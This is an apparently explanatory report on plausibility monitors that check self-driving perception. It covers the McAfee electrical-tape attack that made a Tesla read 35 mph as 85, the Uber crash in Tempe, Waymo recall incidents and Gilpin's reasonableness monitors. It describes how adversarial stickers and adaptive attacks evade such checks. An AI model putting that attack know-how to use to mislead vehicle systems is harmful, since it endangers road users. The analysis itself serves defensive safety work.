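# Commonsense plausibility checks as a safeguard against perception failures and adversarial inputs

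## What a plausibility check does and how it is scored

A self-driving car, or an ordinary car with driver assistance, acts on the output of its perception system, the software that turns sensor data into labelled objects, positions and events. This system might report a pedestrian twelve metres ahead, a green light and a speed limit of 35 mph. Some of its errors are absurd enough that a human passenger would notice them, such as a mailbox crossing the street or a motorway speed limit outside a school. A plausibility check is meant to catch such errors automatically by testing whether a reported object or event fits general knowledge about the world, without access to the true answer. The check is run by a monitor, a component separate from the perception system that judges the system's output or the vehicle's behaviour.

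The monitor doesn't need a better camera, and its designers don't have to anticipate each mistake. How much protection it provides is an empirical question that depends on how many perception errors look implausible and how often true reports do too.

### From image to label

In a camera-based system, a neural network trained on labelled pictures draws a box around each object it finds in each video frame and assigns the object a label and a confidence score. The score measures how strongly the network favours that label over the others it can assign. A network that labels a sign "speed limit 35" with 96% confidence has found a close match between the pixels and that label, but it has not checked whether a 35 mph limit makes sense on that road.

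Such networks err for several reasons. Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues (2021) point out in *AUTO-DISCERN* that a network handles rare situations badly because it learns only an approximate mapping from its training data. Their example is the trouble Tesla's Autopilot had with the flashing lights of police cars and fire trucks. Bad viewing conditions also cause errors. Tesla's current Model Y manual, in *Speed Assist*, lists heavy rain, snow, fog, direct sunlight, a dirty windshield and signs hidden behind objects among the causes of a wrong speed limit. Unusual signs can cause errors even on a clear day. Washington, in *Kia EV9 Owner Says 'It Was Time to Get Up to 90*, relays a driver's account of a car that took a "9H" road sign for a 90 mph limit.

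An adversarial input is something a person deliberately places in the scene or the sensor data to make the system err. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) showed that black and white stickers could make a classifier label a stop sign "Speed Limit 45". *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) extended the method from laboratory classifiers to a commercial car's sign reader.

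### The tape on the 35 mph sign

The best-known case of this kind, and the running example here, comes from the security company McAfee. *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), by Steve Povolny and Shivangee Trivedi, describes 18 months of work that began with a webcam and the researchers' own classifier. They designed stickers that made this classifier read a 35 mph sign as 45. They then put stickers on a sign in front of two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, with Mobileye cameras. The camera read 85. They removed stickers one at a time to find when the trick would fail, and it still worked with a single strip of black electrical tape, about two inches long, that lengthened the middle bar of the 3.

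When the driver double-tapped a lever to engage cruise control, the car set its target speed to the detected limit and accelerated until the driver braked at about 50 mph. According to The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020), the team ran 125 trials with various sticker styles over four days, and the single strip produced a reading of 85 in 25 of its 43 trials, or 58%.

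McAfee itself called the work "highly academic", and Povolny told Beene (2020), in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, that attackers were unlikely to bother before cars drove themselves. Mobileye replied that it had designed the camera to assist a driver, and that the altered sign could fool a human too. This last claim is hard to credit. Many people who saw the sign did not notice the tape, but that does not mean they read the number as 85.

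The flaw probably persists on the 2016 cars, since Tesla said it would not fix that generation of hardware, as TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding* reported. McAfee tested a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's newer camera and got no misreading, in what it described as very limited testing. The closest to a broad follow-up is *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), in which four popular models from 2023 and 2024 were driven past signs with adversarial stickers. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect, including all 18 on speed-limit signs. The two successes both involved stop signs and the same car.

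That result is less reassuring about tape than it sounds, because these attacks were designed to hide a sign from the camera, not to change its number. Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed it, even when the sign had been out of sight for a minute. An attack must therefore succeed at every moment of the approach to hide a sign from such a car, but only once to plant a false one. Turning a 3 into an 8 is arguably closer to planting a false sign, so the same memory could help the attacker.

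### Claim, context, rule, verdict

The monitor stands downstream of the perception system and upstream of whatever acts on its reports. Gilpin (2019), in *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems*, gives a clear early version: the monitor receives only the perception system's output, compares it with a set of commonsense rules, and returns a verdict of reasonable or unreasonable together with an explanation. It never needs to look inside the network, which may be proprietary. (A later section takes up monitors of this rule-based sort.)

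Suppose that the taped sign stands on a city street with shops and pedestrians. The check then runs as follows.

1. Claim: the speed limit here is 85 mph.
2. Context: the road is a city street, there are people on the pavement, and the limit until now was 35 mph.
3. Rule: city streets have limits of 45 mph or less.
4. Verdict: implausible, because 85 exceeds 45.

The rule is invented for illustration, but Jalopnik's *Test Confirms A Tesla Can Be Fooled Into Speeding* made the same point about the real case: nearly any driver would weigh an 85 mph limit against the surroundings and doubt it. The article added that drivers should still doubt the limit if the street had a genuine 85 mph sign. In that case the camera would have read the sign correctly, but the check would still reject the report because it tests whether 85 mph is a plausible limit for that road.

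A driving system can contain a great deal of commonsense reasoning and still lack a plausibility check. Kothawade and colleagues cite the tape trick as a reason to make driving decisions by explicit rules, and they hold that their rules will always produce correct decisions if the rules and the inputs are correct. But the tape makes an input incorrect. Their system takes the speed limit as given, so if that limit is 85, sound reasoning leads the car to drive at 85. A plausibility check has to test whether the input itself is plausible.

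If the tape, or a better-designed sticker, turned the 35 into a 45 instead, the claim would be a limit of 45 mph. With the same context and rule, the verdict would be "plausible", and the car would speed up by ten miles an hour on a street full of pedestrians without the check raising an alarm. This is a plausible error, a wrong perception that fits its surroundings, so a plausibility check has no ground to reject it. McAfee's stickers produced this same misreading, 35 to 45, in the laboratory. An attacker who knew the rule would aim for such an error. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence it must get past is called an adaptive attack.

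A stricter rule that forbade any jump of ten miles an hour would make the monitor flag a large share of genuine signs, because real limits often change by that much.

### Four outcomes

A report is either true or false, and it either fits its surroundings or does not. That gives four outcomes:

| Reported limit | True limit | Judged plausible? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 mph on a city street | 35 mph | No | Error caught |
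| 45 mph on a city street | 35 mph | Yes | Error missed |
| 85 mph on Texas State Highway 130 | 85 mph | No | False alarm |
| 35 mph on a city street | 35 mph | Yes | Correctly passed |

Torque News gives the Texas road's limit as 85 mph. The rule about city streets would not flag its signs. A broader rule that no road has a limit above 80 mph would catch the taped sign just as well, but it would also raise a false alarm on every 85 mph sign along that highway. A monitor that treats everything unusual as false will be wrong whenever something unusual does happen.

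How errors divide between the caught and missed rows depends on the perception system as much as on the monitor. In 2026 the British vehicle-safety organisation Thatcham Research tested the speed-limit displays of three cars on real roads. The BMW i5 was the most accurate, but Auto Express reported that its errors were far from the correct number, while the Tesla Model Y's were usually 10 mph too high or too low. The same plausibility check would therefore probably catch a larger share of the BMW's errors than of the Tesla's.

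### Two neighbouring safeguards

A plausibility check tests whether a label makes sense for the scene, regardless of the network's confidence in it. It would flag an 85 mph limit on a city street even at 99% confidence, and accept a 35 mph limit read from a blurred sign at 40%. A confidence threshold instead discards any label whose score falls below a set level. Because it relies on the perception system's own score, it fails when the network is confidently wrong, which is what an attacker tries to cause.

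A second sensor, or a second source such as a map, can measure the same fact independently. Tesla's *Speed Assist*, from an older Model S manual, describes comparing camera-read signs with GPS data, and Mobileye, replying to McAfee, promised that self-driving cars would back up their cameras with crowd-sourced maps. A map that gives the limit as 35 contradicts a reading of 45 as well as one of 85, so a second source can catch plausible errors that a plausibility check would miss. But somebody has to supply the second measurement and keep it correct. The same manual warns that GPS can place the car on a neighbouring road with a different limit, and a map goes out of date when a council changes the signs.

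In practice the two safeguards overlap, because the monitor needs a source for the information that this is a city street. If that information comes from a map, the monitor is already using a second source. If it comes from the same camera that captured the sign, fog on the lens may corrupt both the claim being checked and the context used to check it. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which two components fail on the same input for a shared reason.

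Some monitors test context consistency instead of applying a written rule about speed. They check whether an object fits the other objects, the place and the time in which the system reports it. Others use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, to judge plausibility. Designers often use VLMs to detect semantic anomalies, which are familiar objects in unfamiliar roles, such as a stop sign printed on a billboard.

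### What happens after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the car acts on it, which it can do in three broad ways. It can discount the report by giving it less weight or none. Tesla's older manual describes something close to this, in which the display dims the sign and the speed warnings stop when the system is uncertain of a limit. The car can also replace the report with another value, such as the limit from its map. Or it can take a fallback action, such as slowing, stopping or asking a remote operator for help. McAfee's demonstration relied on a researcher with a foot on the brake as the fallback.

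These choices place different requirements on the monitor. Replacement requires a better answer, which a plausibility check does not provide, because rejecting 85 does not show whether the limit is 25, 30 or 35. Discounting does little harm when the alarm is false, since a driver passing a genuine 85 sign in Texas only loses sight of a number on a screen. A fallback action can be dangerous, because a car that brakes on a fast highway over a genuine sign creates a hazard. Stronger responses therefore need a lower false alarm rate.

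### Recall, specificity and the base rate

Recall and specificity summarise a monitor's performance. Recall is the share of real errors that the monitor flags. Specificity is the share of normal cases that it does not flag, so one minus the specificity is the false-alarm rate. A monitor can easily reach 100% recall by flagging everything or 100% specificity by flagging nothing, but either approach lowers the other number to zero.

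Neither number gives what an engineer choosing a response most wants to know, which is how likely a given alarm is to be real. That depends on the base rate as well, meaning how often errors occur among all the cases the monitor judges. Bayes' formula combines the three:

share of alarms that are real = (recall × base rate) ÷ [recall × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

If a monitor with 90% recall and 99% specificity checks 100,000 sign readings, of which one in a thousand is wrong, it flags 90 of the 100 wrong readings and 999 of the 99,900 correct ones. About 8% of its 1,089 alarms are therefore real, and the rest are for signs the camera read correctly.

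Catching every error would raise the share of alarms that are real errors only to 9%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. When errors are rare, this share depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, and deliberate attacks are presumably much rarer than one reading in a thousand.

Ordinary errors can be far more common than that. Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham Research calls for Intelligent Speed Assist rethink* reports that the three cars were right at 74% to 90% of the points where the limit changed. Measured by distance driven, the same cars scored 91% to 98%, because a car that shows the right limit along a long stretch of road is counted as right for every mile of it. The European Union's approval test also measures by distance and, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, requires 90%. If a monitor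 judged each change of limit on the best of these cars, the base rate of errors would be about 10%, and with the recall and specificity above, 91% of its alarms would be real. That estimate is generous because it assumes the monitor catches nine errors in ten, which it could not do if most of them were only 10 mph out.

The experimenter chooses the base rate in a laboratory test. Half of the scene descriptions in Gilpin's test set were reasonable and half were unreasonable, which is a sensible way to test whether a monitor can tell the two apart. The monitor in the example would be right in 99 out of 100 alarms on such a set, but in 8 out of 100 on a road with one error per thousand readings.

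## Road incidents: the 2018 Tempe crash, flooded roads, closed freeways and traffic cones

Records of road incidents cannot show how often an error leads to harm, because nobody counts the trips on which the same error did no harm. But they show what went wrong in serious failures on real roads, and so whether a plausibility check could have flagged anything. The most detailed record concerns a pedestrian's death in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. More recent records concern incidents in 2025 and 2026 involving robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company.

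Investigators examined these incidents to find out what went wrong, not to test monitors. They therefore did not establish whether a check would have had grounds for alarm, early enough and with a useful fallback action, so that question has to be analyzed separately for each incident.

### Tempe, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue. The car was driving itself, with an Uber employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

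Uber's system detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path from a goal that went with the label and from the object's tracking history, the places where the system had already detected it. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane got the goal of driving along that lane. An "other" object got no goal, so the system treated it as stationary.

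The system changed the woman's label many times. Whenever it changed an object's label, it predicted the object's path without using its tracking history.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
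| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

When the system first detected her, she was about 350 feet ahead, on the far left of the road, walking towards the car's lane. Each time the system changed her label, it treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for the system to predict movement, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, parallel to the Volvo, as a car or cyclist would. None of these predictions put her in the Volvo's path until the last second and a half.

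At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the pedestrian to the right. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. Uber had programmed a one-second pause in emergencies, called action suppression, during which the system withheld braking while it verified the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. The system did not alert the operator when the pause began.

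When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash, so it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact. The car had slowed slightly before the alert, but only for a right turn on its planned route.

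The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down from about six seconds before impact until one second before it. The agency also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment and for rarely checking on its operators.

Earlier accounts differ from this one. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* put the first detection at about six seconds before impact and 43 mph, began the sequence of labels with "unknown object", and had the system recognise the emergency at 1.3 seconds before impact. It also relayed Uber's statement that emergency braking was switched off whenever the computer drove. The final report more specifically describes the one-second pause, followed by hard braking only if that would prevent the crash. The operator had told investigators that she was not using her phones, but the streaming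 records contradict this. The preliminary report described a stretch of road without direct lighting, but investigators who went to the site at night found that the streetlights lit the woman's path well enough for a driver to see her.

A news summary by Smart Cities Dive included "pedestrian" among the labels that the system alternated between. According to the final report, the system never gave the victim that label. The difference matters because a monitor could have acted on a correct label that kept recurring, but in this case it would never have received one.

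### Where pedestrians cross

Uber's software also assigned no explicit goal, such as crossing the road, to a pedestrian who was not near a crosswalk. It could still predict from the person's speed and direction that they would cross, but only while it kept detecting them and labelling them as a pedestrian.

This plausibility assumption was built into the driving system itself, and it sounded reasonable. Arizona law forbade crossing at that spot, and four signs on the central reservation directed pedestrians to use the crosswalk. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. But the reservation also had an X-shaped decorative brick surface that looked like a footpath. On one day in June 2018, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists along about 500 feet of that road, though a nearby concert had probably raised the numbers.

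Uber had reason to expect people to cross away from crosswalks. Its operators told the NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians during tests. The company used motorised dummies to train its operators for these encounters, but left the possibility out of its software. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, so even if only one trip in a thousand had met somebody crossing mid-block, there would have been 50 such encounters.

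The final report is not entirely consistent about how much harm the assumption did. Its factual section attributes both the wrong predicted path and the system's failure to label the woman as a pedestrian to the missing crosswalk. Its analysis treats the labelling failure as a separate limitation and notes that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system. The analysis is more convincing, because a rule about pedestrians' goals doesn't explain why the system classified the lidar data as a vehicle, and a better rule wouldn't have helped while it did. The popular summary of the crash, that Uber's car was not programmed for jaywalkers, is true but leaves out the relabelling, which probably mattered more.

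Action suppression also rested on a plausibility assumption. Uber told investigators it added the pause because it worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently for a hazard that did not exist. In effect, the software treated an emergency detection as doubtful until it had lasted a second, which is sensible if most such detections are false. In Tempe the detection was correct, and the pause used up 1.0 of the 1.2 seconds left before impact. The NTSB accepted that a momentary pause might be technically reasonable, but concluded that not braking when a crash was unavoidable had made testing on public roads more dangerous.

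### Would a monitor have raised an alarm in Tempe?

Each of the system's reports was unremarkable on its own. A vehicle in the left lane is ordinary, a bicycle in a traffic lane is too, and an unidentified stationary object beside the car's lane could be debris. A monitor that judged each report separately would have passed nearly all of them as plausible errors.

The sequence was implausible because vehicles do not turn into bicycles and stationary objects do not change lanes. The system detected the object where the left-turn lanes begin, then in the left through lane, and then partly in the Volvo's own lane, yet it repeatedly predicted that the object would stay where it was. A monitor could have flagged this contradiction without using the labels if it had kept the object's earlier positions, which Uber's path prediction discarded.

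There was probably enough time for an alarm to stop the car. The NTSB estimated that a driver braking as hard as possible had to start about two seconds before impact to be sure of stopping. The system's own braking limits give a similar figure. Building up to a deceleration of 7 m/s² at no more than 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds. Including that build-up, a complete stop from 44 mph takes about 41 metres, which the car covered in 2.1 seconds. The system's label for the pedestrian had already changed twice by 4.2 seconds before impact. An alarm at that point would have left two seconds to spare, while a monitor that waited until 2.7 seconds before impact would have left little more than half a second.

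Braking later might still have saved her. The Volvo had a factory-built emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but it shut off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated what its system would have done in 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming the sensors worked ideally. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

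The weak point of the imagined monitor is its false-alarm rate. The investigators did not report how often labels flickered for harmless objects such as bushes or parked cars. In an experimental system, they may well have flickered constantly. If so, a monitor that slowed the car each time would have caused the behaviour that Uber introduced the pause to prevent. The monitor would have to start with a mild response, such as easing off the accelerator, and brake harder if the object kept moving towards the car's lane.

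A monitor could also have made things worse. Suppose the perception system had labelled the woman correctly, and the monitor had used the rule already in Uber's software, that people cross at crosswalks. The monitor would then have flagged a correct report as implausible. If it had discounted the report, it would have removed the only correct label in the sequence. Such a rule can safely be used to slow the car down, but never to make it ignore a person.

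After the crash, Uber changed the software so that an object kept its tracking history when its label changed, and so that the software could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing at any location. Uber also removed the pause, allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe, and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This is weak evidence of general improvement, because the company knew which crash it had to prevent. Uber also reported that removing the pause had not led to more false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. The next section describes a separate commonsense monitor that researchers have since run on a simulated replay of the crash.

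### Stopped school buses

Waymo's cars carry no operator, so a wrong inference directly affects how the car drives. Waymo describes one such error in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. These reports give the manufacturer's version of events. They are also brief, with more detail about the car's behaviour than about its sensor data.

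Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and stay stopped. From September 2025 some Waymo cars stopped, or nearly stopped, and then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The cars had detected the bus, but Waymo had designed them not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August had also changed how they predicted the behaviour of other road users. As a result, a car waiting for a bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off to get out of the way.

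Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this fault and knew of no collisions. Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo's number is not directly comparable because it covers only citations the company traced to this fault. In November 2025, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over waiting for a stopped school bus.

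A plausibility check would have had good reason to raise an alarm here. A bus with its stop arm out is picking up or dropping off children, so it is not waiting for an oncoming car to move. One written rule covers this case. The check would also have had time to run, because the car was stopped or nearly stopped, and the fallback was to stay there. However, the label "school bus" was correct, so the check would have had to examine an inference about what the bus was about to do.

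The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a less encouraging incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, two months after the update. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus that was loading students. It then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

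The car stopped and asked a human agent, which is what designers usually want after an alarm. A monitor that raised the same doubt and chose the same fallback action would have led to the same violation. Four other vehicles had passed the bus before the agent replied, so a monitor that relied on other drivers' behavior would have indicated that there was no need to stop. The NTSB has not yet explained the agent's mistake.

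In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 update had worked at all. A Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), reported that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. The public record doesn't show whether a monitor with the one written rule above would have done better, since it might have needed to recognise the stop arm in the same conditions in which the cars failed to respond to it.

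### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away. Nobody was hurt.

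The software detected the water and slowed the car, but it should have stopped it. A plausibility check would have had no reason to reject the report "deep water ahead", and rejecting it would have been dangerous. Only a monitor that checked the vehicle's behaviour could have helped, by detecting that the car was still driving towards something its own software had classed as possibly impassable. The car had already slowed, so there was presumably time to stop. Stopping on a fast road in heavy rain risks a collision from behind, but that risk is smaller than the risk of driving into a flood.

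Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, on the day of the incident it restricted where and in what weather its cars could drive, so that fewer would encounter flooded high-speed roads. This did not correct the faulty decision. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, the final remedy was still under development, and the agency asked for an amended report describing it.

### Closed freeways and a hidden police officer

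The freeway-closure incidents are harder to classify. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and lists two groups of events. On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones, six times in all. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into freeway lanes with active construction.

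Waymo gave the cause as wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone, and the amended filing that NHTSA received on 2 July kept that wording. Only the second of these is a perception failure. A check on perception would not stop a car that recognises the construction zone but wrongly chooses to drive into it to avoid another hazard.

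In Phoenix, a plausibility check could have done little before the cars entered the zone. The cars failed to recognise a sign, and a missed sign produces no report for a monitor to reject. An apparently open freeway ramp is also plausible. A second source of information would have been more useful. Waymo described the Phoenix zones as planned in advance, so someone had a schedule of closures that could have contradicted what the cars perceived.

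Once a car was inside the closed area, it had more cues available, including a lane bounded by cones, perhaps machinery, and the absence of other traffic. A context-consistency monitor could have raised an alarm if the perception system reported those cues, which is unclear from the filing. It would have had time to do so, since the cars drove on at speed. A car that stops may be standing among road workers, and one that leaves has to cross the line of cones back into fast traffic, so slowing to a crawl and calling a remote operator is probably the least bad fallback.

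Waymo said it would improve the software so that cars avoided construction zones and detected when they were already in one. According to the recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, updates began on 16 June and freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

In November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department did so because three cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a Highway Patrol car that was holding back traffic. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes this as an attempt to pass a rolling road block. Software that has no model of road blocks treats a police car doing this as a slow vehicle with room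 to overtake.

Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and issued two more recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles. Waymo was still working on the remedy for closed lanes, and reported no collisions or injuries from those events.

The other November recall concerned intersections where a person directs traffic, and it did follow a collision. Claims Journal reports that a Waymo car had obeyed a police officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. The car seems to have stopped following the officer's instruction when it lost sight of the officer, though the published accounts do not say so explicitly.

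If so, the error resembles the one in Tempe, where the software discarded an object's past when its label changed. A monitor could have flagged the error simply because an officer who was directing traffic two seconds ago is very likely still there. Waiting a little longer would have done almost no harm. Waymo completed its software update for this problem on 6 November.

### Traffic cones in Denver

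In all of these cases the car misread a situation that nobody had set up to fool it. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026), which draws on the Denver Post, describes a simple, deliberate attack in Denver in the autumn of 2026. A man pulls his Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo car so that it stops. He then sets out orange traffic cones, which the car treats as marking an area it must not enter, and throws eggs at it.

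Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that police attribute at least 30 eggings to a man in Denver since Waymo began its service there in September. That figure counts eggings, so he may have trapped fewer cars with cones than Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) implies. His motive is unknown. His car is registered to a company that supplies vehicles to drivers for Lyft, a competitor of Waymo. The district attorney's office did not think a crime had occurred, because there was no damage, but it was collecting evidence in case that changed.

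The cones are an adversarial input, but they are real traffic cones, and the perception system identifies and locates them correctly. McAfee's tape, by contrast, made a camera misread the number on a sign. Because every label in the Denver case is true, a check on perception has nothing to reject, however well it is designed.

A monitor could instead check whether the cones have any authority. They stand in an ordinary street with no roadworks, signs or workers, and a man has just taken them out of a private car. These are grounds for suspicion, and there is plenty of time to act on them because the taxi is stationary. Choosing a response is harder. If the monitor discounts the cones, the car needs a rule for when to drive past real cones, and people do sometimes put cones in odd places for good reason, for instance when a resident marks off a hole or a fallen cable.

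The Bay Area cars had driven between real cones into an active construction site. Tuning a monitor to free the taxis in Denver would make that error more likely, and tuning it to keep cars out of construction sites would make the Denver trick more reliable. The eggings had cost Waymo about $2,000 in total, whereas a car that enters a work zone at speed can kill someone, so it makes sense to accept some trapped taxis in order to have the cars obey cones.

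The drawbacks of stopping are harder to accept when many cars stop at once. During a major power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars froze and blocked traffic because the traffic lights were out, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Here too the cars had no false object to reject, since the lights really were out.

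For a single taxi in Denver, the sensible fallback is to stay put while a remote operator checks the cameras. The operator could release the car as soon as the Corolla had gone, if they judged the scene better than the agent who was asked about the school bus in Austin.

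## Reasonableness monitors built on a commonsense database

In Tempe, Uber's software labelled one woman as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle within about three seconds, and nothing in the car flagged those changes as a sign of error. From 2018 to 2020, Leilani Gilpin, then a doctoral student at MIT, worked on what she called a reasonableness monitor, which could flag reports like these.

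Gilpin (2018), in *Reasonableness Monitors*, set out the principle that each part of a machine should be able to explain the behaviour of the parts it works with. If it can't, a part has failed or been subverted by an attacker, or communication between the parts has broken down. A monitor built on this principle needs enough general knowledge to explain ordinary events, and Gilpin took much of that knowledge from an existing database.

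### From a sentence to a verdict

Gilpin's doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (2020), gives the fullest description of a reasonableness monitor. The monitor takes a sentence with at least a subject and a verb, such as an image caption generated by a neural network, and combines two older resources to check whether it is reasonable.

One resource is ConceptNet, a network of everyday facts in which each link joins two words or phrases by a relation, as in "Dog IsA animal". Liu (2004) describes an early version, which a program generated from 700,000 sentences written by more than 14,000 contributors to a website. The other is Roger Schank's 1970s theory of meaning, which reduced verbs to a small set of primitive acts. Gilpin used the physical ones: ingesting, expelling, grasping, propelling and moving, the last of which merges two of Schank's acts. Each act restricts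 what can perform it and what it can be performed on.

Her standard example is "a mailbox crosses the street".

1. Parse the sentence. A standard language tool tags each word as a noun, verb and so on, and a set of patterns then picks out the actor (a mailbox), the verb (crosses) and the object (the street).
2. Find the primitive act. Gilpin chose a few anchor words for each act, such as "eat" and "drink" for ingesting, or "move" and "go" for moving. The monitor follows IsA links in ConceptNet from the verb to the nearest anchor. "Cross" leads to moving.
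3. Find the categories of the nouns. The main anchors here are person, animal, plant, object, vehicle and weather. A mailbox is an object.
4. Test the roles. People, animals and vehicles can move by themselves, but objects can't, so the mailbox cannot be the actor.
5. Look for context that would excuse the contradiction. This sentence has none.
6. Give the verdict, "unreasonable", with an explanation built from the rule that failed. For a similar sentence about a laptop, the explanation is that a laptop is an object that cannot move on its own.

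The verdict changes to "reasonable" if the description is "a mailbox crosses the street in a hurricane". The parser extracts the added phrase, and the monitor classifies a hurricane as a force that can push things, so it changes the act from moving to propelling. Its rules allow weather to propel and objects to be propelled. Gilpin entered hurricanes, earthquakes, tornadoes and floods by hand as conditions extreme enough to make an otherwise unreasonable event reasonable, so the monitor doesn't use ConceptNet to recognise the hurricane.

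A monitor needs some exception like this because wind does blow things across roads. But the exception also covers false reports. During a storm, the monitor would accept a report of a mailbox crossing the road even if the perception system had mistaken a pedestrian for a mailbox. The monitor also needs information about the weather, which a camera that labels objects does not normally provide.

The categories are also coarse. Gilpin's table of permitted roles, read literally, allows objects to grasp and vehicles to ingest, so the monitor would accept "a mailbox grabs a dog" and "a truck eats a tree". A finer table would catch these, but it would require writing more rules, and real events could violate them in more ways.

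This scheme does not cover McAfee's taped sign. None of Schank's primitives applies to "The speed limit is 85 mph", which has no actor performing a physical act. Gilpin's second version of the monitor could handle the sign in principle, because it accepts any rule that an engineer writes in a standard rule language. But the engineer would have to supply the knowledge that city streets have low limits, which would remove most of the appeal of a ready-made commonsense database.

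Gilpin used this second version to check a car's intended actions as well as descriptions of scenes. She took the rules from the Massachusetts driving handbook. A script collected sentences containing words such as "if" and "because" and turned them into 221 candidate rules, which she cut to 90. These rules cover the car's own conduct, whereas *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) uses rules about other drivers.

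Written rules have the advantage that anyone can inspect them for errors. In the 2019 workshop paper, for example, Gilpin printed a rule under which a car breaks the safe-driving policy if a pedestrian is in its path. The thesis swaps the two outcomes, so that the car complies only when a pedestrian is in its path. Given the test results below, the error is probably in the printed listing, not the program, but it would have been a serious fault in a running monitor.

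### One hundred sentences and a hamburger

Gilpin wrote 100 scene descriptions to test the monitor, half of them reasonable. Gilpin and Kagal (2019), in *A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines*, reported that it judged 82 of them correctly. The thesis breaks down the other 18, which makes it possible to fill in the whole table:

| Descriptions | Flagged | Passed |
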